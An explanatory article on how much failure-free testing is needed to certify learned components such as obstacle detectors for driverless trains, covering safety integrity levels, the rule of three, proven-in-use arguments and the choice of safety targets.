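# Certifying AI components by testing or by design: how much test data a safety claim needs and what it costs

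## Two ways to show that a learned component is safe

A learned component of a technical system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. One example is a neural network that detects obstacles in the camera images of a driverless train. Driverless metros are common, but physical barriers keep their tracks clear. On an open regional line, a person, a car or a fallen tree can be on the track, and a human driver watches for them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) takes its case study from the German project safe.trAIn, whose researchers set out to produce a sound safety argument for a driverless regional train on such a line.

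In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) say the detection system must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through. It must also recognise people who have strayed into that space or close enough for the train's suction to reach them, and it must avoid emergency braking without cause. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), all at the train manufacturer Alstom, report that the railway industry uses AI only where safety does not depend on it, and they name obstacle detection as one task where it is still not used.

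An independent assessor needs a performance target, and evidence that the component meets it, before the network may decide alone with nobody on board to overrule it. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, point out in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that no vision system will detect every obstacle, so the target cannot be perfect detection.

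### The terms of a safety claim

Certification is the formal decision by an authority, or a body acting for it, that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. The applicant supports the request with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system is acceptably safe. Before certification, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers identify the hazards and estimate how likely and severe they are. They then choose safeguards, turn these into safety requirements, build the system to meet them, and check that they built it correctly and that it serves its safety purpose.

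For main-line railways in the European Union, the applicant can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No industry has a general code of practice for safety-critical machine learning, according to Thomas and Conrad, so the safety target has to come mainly from a comparison or an estimate.

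A numerical target takes one of two forms. The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour or per kilometre, and it suits equipment that controls something continuously. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the component fails when it needs to act, for example when an obstacle is on the track. Multiplying this probability by the frequency of such situations gives the failure rate. If an obstacle blocks the line once in 1,000 operating hours and the detector misses one obstacle in 100, dangerous misses occur once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Only dangerous failures count towards the target. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a system can fail often and still be safe if its failures are harmless. Braking a train for a plastic bag may be a harmless failure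 if the braking injures nobody.

Functional safety standards sort these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level combines a band of tolerable failure rates with a set of development measures. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the bands for railways in failures per hour. IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems, also has bands for functions that are rarely called on to act.

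| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures in continuous operation | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

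On the Copenhagen Metro, door management is a SIL 3 function, while the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the failure rates allowed at these levels with the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and conclude that the models fall short. The gap is real, but the two measures use different units. Accuracy usually refers to single images, and a train approaching an obstacle takes many images of it, so a detector can miss the obstacle in some frames and still report it in time. But a single cause, such as an obstacle as dark as the ballast, can also make the detector miss it in every frame.

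A target must also state where it applies. The operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions under which the system may operate, such as routes, speeds and weather. In the ODD for a network that inspects welds, for example, experts set limits on image brightness, restricted rotation to between −30 and +30 degrees, and allowed the workpiece to shift by at most 5 millimetres. The operational profile adds how often each kind of input occurs in real use, so two railway lines with the same ODD can have different profiles.

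Finally, a component can pass a test by luck. The confidence level is one minus the largest chance that a component that does not meet the requirement would still pass. At 95 per cent confidence, at most one in twenty components that narrowly miss the requirement would pass. The confidence level describes the test, so it does not mean that a component that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

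### The analytical and the statistical route

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland approach this problem from the assessor's side. They begin by simplifying it. An assessor can treat the system as a black box when determining which SIL a function needs, because the answer depends on what happens when the system fails. An assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. An autonomous driving system needs one, whether or not it contains a neural network.

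Showing that the system reaches its SIL is harder. In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) divide the safety case into two parts. The first covers the hardware and software that execute the network. The usual methods work here because the program only has to compute a fairly simple formula. The second covers wrong decisions by a network that runs exactly as programmed. The applicant has to allocate part of the tolerable failure rate to these decisions and then show that the network stays within that share. Braband and Schäbe see two ways to show this.

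The statistical route is proof by testing. Developers train the network, freeze it, and test it on a very large sample of situations for which they know the right answer. They can simulate the situations or run the network on a train without acting on its output. If it makes no mistake in n cases, its probability of a wrong decision is at most 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. It is difficult to gather enough cases when the relevant events are rare, and to make the sample representative of later operation.

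The analytical route is a form of proof by design, a family that also includes evidence from the development process and from the surrounding architecture. Here the applicant derives the error probability from a mathematical model of the data and of the method. Braband and Schäbe worked through a deliberately simple case in 2020. A classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measured value with a threshold z. The values of the left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, so the chance of misclassifying a left object is

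α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier learns m and σ from a sample, which leaves them uncertain. Braband and Schäbe therefore insert the least favourable values within their confidence limits, and add 2γ, where γ is the chance that a true value lies outside its limits. SIL 1 permits a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. They give half of it to the hardware and half to the algorithm, which leaves α + 2γ = 0.05, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

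If m and σ are known, an α of 0.025 puts the threshold about two standard deviations above the mean. Dividing the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 in the same proportions requires an α of 0.000025, which moves the threshold to only about four standard deviations above the mean. A test would need some 120,000 correct decisions in a row to support that α at 95 per cent confidence. The normal model can support it with less data because the curve also covers values that nobody has measured, but the claim fails if real values depart from the curve in that range. Braband and Schäbe therefore call their example academic, because they assumed the true distribution, whereas in practice the applicant would have to justify it. They expect this to be easier for sensor data with a known physical structure, and hard for neural networks. It is difficult to imagine a formula for the distribution of everything that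 can appear in front of a train.

Braband and Schäbe concluded in 2022 that tests or operating experience can demonstrate the tolerable failure rate for a low SIL, but that a higher SIL needs an analytical model. In the same article they nevertheless call the statistical route feasible, especially where developers can collect data automatically. These two judgements are only partly consistent. Automatic collection makes each test hour cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of hours required, and somebody must also establish the right answer for every recorded scene. Braband and Schäbe do not say up to which SIL they consider the route feasible. In 2020 they had been more sceptical, noting that it is hard in practice to accumulate enough failure-free hours. They saw only two ways to avoid an extensive assessment: keep the AI out of safety-relevant functions, or let a simpler system with the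 required SIL check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

On either route, Braband and Schäbe require training and validation data that represent the operating environment, an environment that does not change afterwards, and clear rules for outliers. Developers may not validate the network on its training data. They must validate it inside the system where it will work, and a period of safety trials must follow.

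### Why approval by design transfers badly to neural networks

No manufacturer of signalling software tests it for 100,000 years. Assessors approve such software mostly on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. Software does not wear out, so any error in it was there from the start, and careful development can keep errors out or find them. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that software assurance consists largely of static analysis, such as the examination of requirements and specifications, and ask how this work can support a probability of failure. They split the probability into two cases:

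P(failure) = P(failure if fault-free) × P(fault-free) + P(failure if faulty) × P(faulty).

Software without faults does not fail, so the first product is zero. The second product shrinks as confidence that the software has no faults grows.

This reasoning is of little use for a vision network, because its developers know that it is not free of faults and will misread some images. The National Academies committee states that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that system designers must take this into account. Developers can still try to examine the network closely enough to bound its errors, but the usual tools are poorly suited to this.

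*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) identifies three gaps in DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software. One is traceability. Developers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. But a neural network's behaviour is encoded in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can identify which weights implement a requirement such as "detect a person at the edge of the track".

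Code coverage is also less informative for a neural network than for ordinary software. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have executed, because a branch that no test reached may hide an unintended function. A network's code has hardly any branches. It multiplies and adds in the same order for every input, and in one experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues cite, a single random input executed 100 per cent of the code. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of what the network will do with the next image. Testers also cannot show that they have covered the requirements expressed in the weights, because nobody can identify those requirements by reading the weights.

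The remaining gap is in verification. Human reviewers normally check that detailed requirements are accurate and consistent, but they cannot do this for millions of numbers. Test data can replace some of these reviews, but the safety argument then relies partly on testing again.

Despite these gaps, a learned component can satisfy all the objectives that apply at Level D of the aviation standard DO-178C. The standard has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues treat a trained and frozen network as a set of low-level requirements, for which Level D has no objectives. Levels A to C do have such objectives, so the gaps remain there. Thomas and Conrad find the same three problems under the railway software standard EN 50716. They judge that a single learned component, with a finely subdivided ODD and well-controlled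 training data, might reach the grade below SIL 1 or an initial level of safety integrity, but that most safety-critical applications need more than this.

Proving the behaviour directly, rather than working from the weights, requires a precise statement of what to prove, and the National Academies committee points out that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Formal methods also do not scale to large networks, so the committee concludes that verification must rely on testing.

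### Repeatable errors and random inputs

Testing for a failure rate assumes that the component has one. This is natural for hardware, because load, material and wear vary, and two identical relays fail at different times. A frozen network, by contrast, gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image, and will probably give it for a similar image too. Braband and Schäbe ask whether anyone may put into service a system known to react wrongly to certain data. One could exclude those inputs and similar ones from use, or require a validation without any errors. But errors may still turn up during trials or in operation, and Braband and Schäbe conclude that one will probably have to tolerate some and count them against the permitted failure rate.

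The two had already given the mathematical reason why such a count makes sense. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, describe software as a fixed mapping from sequences of inputs to outputs. Some sequences lead to a wrong output and the great majority do not. The mapping contains no chance, but the world decides which sequence comes next. For a component that acts on separate demands, this gives a simple formula, which *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) sets out for software in general:

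probability of failure on demand = sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the component gets wrong,

where P(x) is the frequency of input x in the operational profile. For continuous operation, a limit theorem shows that many independent and individually rare triggers add up to a Poisson process. Failures then arrive at a constant average rate λ, and the chance of none in a time t is e^(−λt). Schäbe and Braband attach conditions. The inputs must arrive at random, the pattern of use must stay the same over time, each error must be rare and independent of the others, and the system must restart after a failure.

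The Therac-25 shows how a fixed error can look random. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Another made the software skip its safety checks when a counter overflowed to zero, which happened occasionally. Both faults were in the machine from the beginning, but the accidents must have seemed random to the people who used it.

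A rate obtained in this way depends on both the component and its surroundings. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in ten on rainy nights and one in a thousand otherwise. If 1 per cent of obstacles appear on rainy nights, its probability of failure on demand is about 0.002, within the SIL 2 band. On a line where the share is 20 per cent, the same detector with the same weights has a probability of about 0.021 and drops to SIL 1. Schäbe and Braband give the example of a navigation subsystem that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, with less testing because of its good record. The new rocket accelerated faster sideways, the software could not convert the larger values, and both the main and the backup computer crashed on the first flight in 1996.

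## How much failure-free testing a failure rate requires

Statistical certification relies on the rule that n correct decisions in a row support an error probability of at most 3/n. The short calculation behind this rule also gives the amount of testing needed for other confidence levels and for tests that include failures.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Suppose that a component fails each test with probability p, and that one result has no bearing on the next. The component then passes a single test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants a component that only just misses the requirement to have a small chance of passing, at most α:

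(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms on both sides gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

At 95 per cent confidence α is 0.05, and ln(1/0.05) is 2.996. Statisticians round this to 3 and call the result the rule of three. A claim that p is at most 0.01 therefore needs about 300 passed tests (exactly 299). Raising the confidence to 99 per cent changes the 3 to 4.6, which requires only about 50 per cent more tests, whereas making the limit on p ten times lower requires ten times as many.

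For a component that runs continuously, the amount of testing is measured in hours rather than number of tests. If the failure rate λ is constant, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α gives t = ln(1/α)/λ, which is about 3/λ at 95 per cent confidence. The hours can be split among identical units if their results are independent.

Aviation standards cover failure rates from one failure per thousand hours to one per billion, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), while automotive standards begin at one per million. The durations in the table assume 95 per cent confidence and units that run day and night.

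| Target, per demand or per hour | Tests or hours without failure, 95% | Tests or hours without failure, 99% | Duration for one unit | Duration for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 12.5 days | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years | 4 months |
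| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These figures hold only if nothing fails. If the test plan allows one failure, the chance that a component with failure rate λ passes a test of t hours is e^(−λt)(1 + λt), which falls to 0.05 when λt is about 4.7. The test therefore takes 4.7/λ hours instead of 3/λ. Allowing two failures takes 6.3/λ, and allowing ten takes 17/λ.

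The assessor must fix the permitted number of failures before the test starts. Suppose a developer plans a failure-free test, sees one failure, and extends the test from 3/λ to 4.7/λ hours. A component exactly at the limit can then pass in two ways, which together give it a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5. Extending the test also relies on nobody repairing the component. Schäbe and Braband write that a component usually counts as a different one once its developers have fixed a bug, and in that case the count of hours restarts from zero.

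A failure-free test also rejects many components that meet the limit. A component whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of running for 3/λ hours without failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent. To pass with 95 per cent probability, the component needs a failure rate nearly sixty times below the limit. A developer whose component is only somewhat better than the target needs a longer test that allows a few failures.

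### Life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure when testing systems like aircraft controls. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten, which would take 114,000 years.

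This is only the average wait for one failure, with no stated confidence level. Butler and Finelli therefore also design a test with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a system that meets the target and about a 1 per cent chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. The test ends at the third failure, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 units. An assessor could accept a good system earlier, after 93 years with fewer than three failures.

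When software fails during testing, developers normally find the fault, repair it and continue testing, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this failure history and predicts the failure rate of the version after the latest repair. If the prediction is right, developers don't have to test that version for the full failure-free period.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a 1982 experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, and its logarithm fell roughly along a straight line. A controller that reads its inputs ten times a second processes 360,000 of them in a ten-hour mission, so the target of 10⁻⁹ per mission allows a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If that trend continued, the program would reach this value after 23 repairs.

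But developers can repair a fault only after it has appeared. The 23rd fault appears about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, the developers would wait 340,000 years for it. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last necessary fault ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. With the model, developers can skip the long test of the final version, but finding the last faults takes about as long. The calculation also assumes that the straight line continues over a further factor of more than 10¹¹, where nobody has any data.

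Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year by asking how much a record without failures says about the future. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993), they consider an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, this observer should expect the system to survive another s hours with probability

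t / (t + s).

When s = t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another billion hours is only about one in a million. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours must either watch the system run without failure for a billion hours or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

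Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in the development process, experience with similar products, redundancy and formal proof, and found none strong enough for the most extreme targets. A program may well be that reliable, but its developers have no way to demonstrate it.

The dependence on earlier confidence is still under discussion. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, reports that strong claims remain hard to prove even after its writer and colleagues reworked the best-known mileage calculation for driverless cars to take such confidence into account.

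### Three mileages for a driverless car

That calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The report estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmark is the 2013 record of human drivers in the US, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed at 95 per cent confidence and the time 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

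| Event | To show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs during the test | To estimate the rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
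| Reported crashes | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The figure of 275 million miles for bounding the fatality rate also comes from the rule of three. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet that causes none is probably no worse than they are. But even a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would cause 2.4 deaths on average over the same distance, and would have only a 9 per cent chance of causing none. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate.

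Estimating the fatality rate takes far more driving because it requires observing many deaths. If deaths occur at random, a count of x typically varies by about √x, so its relative uncertainty shrinks only as 1/√x. For a precision of 20 per cent, Kalra and Paddock need (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A precision of 5 per cent would take about 1,500 deaths and 141 billion miles.

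Showing an improvement is hard for the same reason. The required distance is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human fatality rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the driverless fleet. The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives a truly safer fleet an 80 per cent chance of showing it. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a fleet that is 20 per cent safer about 99. Chance typically moves the second number by 10 in either direction, so the difference of 25 is large enough to stand out, but not by much. After 5 billion miles the fleet would have only an even chance of proving its advantage. If it were just 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

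The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components, but even that level would still require 64 million failure-free miles, down from 275 million. Other simplifications make the RAND figures too low. Kalra and Paddock treat the human fatality rate as exactly known and constant, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Any uncertainty about this benchmark increases the required distance.

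Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticizes the RAND estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution. Using methods from epidemiology and crash data from real fleets, Young estimates that only millions of test miles are needed for California, the United States and China. The estimate for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

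The choice of distribution cannot explain a large reduction in the required mileage. The 275 million miles come from the binomial distribution, and Kalra and Paddock use the normal distribution only for larger counts, where it is a good approximation. To show with 95 per cent confidence, from mileage alone, that a fleet's death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive at least about 275 million miles, a number that "millions" can include. A much smaller requirement would need a higher benchmark rate or additional evidence.

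### Hours of operation for each SIL

Developers can also collect the hours in ordinary service and claim that the component is proven in use, but the arithmetic is the same. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) applies it to the highest failure rate that each SIL permits. Braband and Schäbe (2020) quote hours for two of the levels, and their figure for SIL 1 is ten times Ladkin's.

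| Level | Hours for the highest permitted rate, 95% | Hours for the lowest rate in the band, 95% | Hours in Braband and Schäbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | not given |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | not given |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

Braband and Schäbe credit their two figures to a 2018 publication by Braband and colleagues and do not derive them. The figures are inconsistent, because the permitted failure rate drops by a factor of 1,000 between SIL 1 and SIL 4 but the test hours rise by a factor of only 100.

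A deliberate tenfold safety margin does not seem to explain the SIL 1 figure, because the same margin would raise the SIL 4 figure to 3 × 10⁹ hours, and Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁸. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineering article by a chip manufacturer, mentions a possible reason for using the bottom of a SIL band, which would create such a margin. A component is only one part of a safety function, so it may receive only a tenth of the permitted failure rate.

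In 2015, Schäbe and Braband gave 300,000 hours without dangerous failures as the minimum for SIL 1, citing IEC 61508. This agrees with Ladkin and with the rule of three. The later figure of 3 × 10⁶ hours is most likely a factor-of-ten error, and 300,000 hours is the figure to use for a component that is allowed the full SIL 1 failure rate.

The railway standard EN 50129 recommends much less operating experience than these calculations require. Schäbe and Braband quote its 2003 edition, which recommends one million hours of operation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, along with at least two years of experience, a safety analysis and detailed records of changes. One million hours without failure support a claimed failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95 per cent confidence, which is within SIL 1. A purely statistical claim would need 30 times as many hours for SIL 3 and 300 times as many for SIL 4, so claims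 at these levels also depend on the other evidence that the standard recommends.

The Therac-25 radiation machine shows how little a short failure-free record proves. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without failure by the day before the first accident in June 1985. By the rule of three, that gives an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, six times too high for SIL 1. By January 1987 the operating time had roughly doubled and there had been six failures, which is again a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The exact match is a coincidence, since the hours are a rough estimate and the software had probably changed, but the clean record of 1985 was compatible with the accidents that followed.

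Even a long failure-free record may not be valid evidence for a failure rate. Ladkin describes a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours, three times the requirement. The formula assumes that the chance of failure in the next hour is the same whatever happened before, but an operating system keeps traces of its past in memory, and a failure can build up over a long run. Ladkin considers treating each complete run, from start to shutdown, as one test. The client would then have to show that future runs will have the same distribution of inputs as the logged ones, and Ladkin sees no practical way to do this.

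The operator must also notice every failure. If half of the dangerous failures go unrecorded, a failure-free log must cover twice as many hours to support the same claim. According to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to the same mailing list for safety engineers, most specialists in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have enough data of the required quality even for SIL 2.

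### Where testing alone is feasible

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues the opposite for some kinds of software. He first explains why a number is useful. In his example, a system fails if a mechanical part fails, or if software and its mechanical backup both fail. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, and the backup has a rate of 10⁻². Analysts often give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the mechanical part look like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁴, assuming they fail independently. That is ten times the rate of the mechanical part, so the engineers should work on the software or its backup first. An estimate that is right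 to within a factor of ten is enough for this decision.

Ashmore's team built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service, which ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. Supporting a claim that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁶ per demand, at 99 per cent confidence, takes 4.61 million failure-free tests, which one core can run in four hours. For small programs, the team could test every possible input instead of relying on statistics. Software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no values has about 134 million possible inputs, and a machine with 32 cores can test them all within a day.

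The testing could be this fast because the inputs were small and an executable formal specification supplied the right answer for each test. Camera images have neither advantage. Three 8-bit integers hold only as much data as three grey pixels, so nobody can try every possible image. Without a formal specification, people usually have to establish the right answers. Ashmore excludes real-time software from his argument. With a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, such software would need 4.61 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible.

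Butler and Finelli had already shown that the testing time required depends heavily on how many inputs a system receives per hour. They kept the target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs per second then needs 1.14 million years of testing. With one input per hour, the time falls to 32 years, and with one per month, to 16 days. They warn that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking an answer may take longer than computing it.

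An obstacle detector has some of this advantage if obstacles are rare. Suppose an obstacle blocks the line once in 1,000 hours and the detector may dangerously miss one once in 10⁸ hours. It may then miss at most one obstacle in 100,000. Testers can support this with 300,000 independent obstacle encounters instead of 300 million hours of mostly empty track. They would still need separate tests for dangerous behaviour when no obstacle is present.

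For a function that acts on demand, testing alone can reasonably support a probability of failure of 10⁻² with 300 independent cases, or 10⁻³ with 3,000. A probability of 10⁻⁴ requires 30,000 cases, which is feasible if the situations are easy to record or stage. A target of 10⁻⁶ is realistic only if a computer can both produce valid test cases and check the answers.

For continuous operation, the lowest failure rate that testing can practically support depends on the size of the fleet. One unit can support a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour in 3.4 years, and ten units can support 10⁻⁵ in the same time. A fleet of 1,000 can support 10⁻⁷, the least demanding rate within SIL 3, but only if all units remain unchanged for those 3.4 years and something else prevents their failures from causing harm. The same fleet would need 34 years to support even the least demanding rate within SIL 4. Butler and Finelli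 consider statistical proof infeasible for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

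## How the choice of safety target changes the amount of testing

Showing that a system misses no more than one obstacle in 100 takes about 300 test encounters, while showing that it fails no more than once in 10⁸ hours takes about 300 million hours of testing. Railway experts have proposed targets close to both of these for driverless trains, so how an applicant derives the target can affect the amount of testing more than any refinement of the test.

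### Three ways to accept a risk

EU Implementing Regulation 402/2013 governs this choice for significant changes to main-line railways. Braband, Kinas and colleagues explain the rules in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, edited by Oetting and Milius (2023). A hazard needs no further risk analysis if a relevant code of practice covers it. Normally the whole railway sector must recognise the code, and the assessor must be able to inspect it. No such code exists for obstacle detection by machine learning, although Thomas and Conrad think some existing railway rules could be used in a risk estimate.

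Explicit risk estimation starts from the possible harm and works back to a tolerable failure rate. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) gives the harmonised European design targets as 10⁻⁷ per hour for an accident that kills one person and 10⁻⁹ for one that kills several. To turn these into a target for obstacle detection, the applicant needs the timetable, the braking performance, the route geometry, the frequency of obstacles, the consequences of a collision and the range of the horn.

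Braband, Kinas and colleagues judged that Germany lacks the data to estimate so many parameters reliably, so in the research project ATO-RISK they used a matrix from a German standard. Analysts assign each failure to a class of accident, choosing a severe but credible outcome rather than the average one. They then account for barriers that could still prevent the accident, and derive the safety requirement. According to Thomas and Conrad, the requirements for selected driving functions range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. At the highest failure rates allowed at these levels, proof by testing would take between 300,000 and 30 million failure-free hours.

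The barriers can change the result considerably. In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste and Viacava (2025) examined the parts of an automated train other than perception, which a separate team handled. They gave credit for existing barriers such as automatic train protection, which independently stops a train from exceeding its speed limit. The system's designers had assumed that the driving module needs only basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1, but the analysis could not confirm this. An applicant who wants a lower target because of independent protection has to show that the protection exists.

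The third option is comparison with a reference system. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and be similar to the new system in its functions, interfaces, operation and environment. Driverless metros, with their protected tracks, can serve as a reference for only a few requirements. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver qualifies, because the regulation requires similar functions rather than identical ones, and experts regard a colour camera as similar to the human eye. A system with other sensors, such as laser scanners, needs an additional argument that it is at least as safe.

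### One miss in 100 encounters

The safe.trAIn project's target is a system that is "overall as good as driver". *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) translates this into a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand, citing ATO-RISK and further analysis. The project chose a target per demand because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. It equates this probability with the share of obstacles that the system fails to report in a set of scenarios with known right answers. The scenarios have to cover people on the track and objects heavy enough to endanger the passengers.

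This target requires 299 independent encounters without a miss at 95 per cent confidence, by the formula for failure-free tests. Comparing it with an hourly target requires an estimate of how often a train meets an obstacle. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, used records of 921 incidents over 25 months in one European region, which has about 700 train trips a day. If each trip lasts 1.5 hours, as they assume, the trains ran for about 800,000 hours and had 1.2 incidents per 1,000 hours. The records include wild animals and thrown stones, and they leave out obstacles that drivers avoided hitting. One encounter in 1,000 hours is therefore only an order-of-magnitude assumption, and the table also shows other frequencies.

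| Assumed frequency of obstacles | Misses per hour if the system misses 1% | Hours in service to meet 299 obstacles | Share it may miss under a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour | Encounters without a miss to support that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
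| Once in 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

If a train meets one obstacle every 1,000 hours, the 1 per cent target allows 1,000 times as many misses as a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Most of the saving in test effort comes from allowing more misses. The two targets would be equally strict only if a train met an obstacle once in a million hours.

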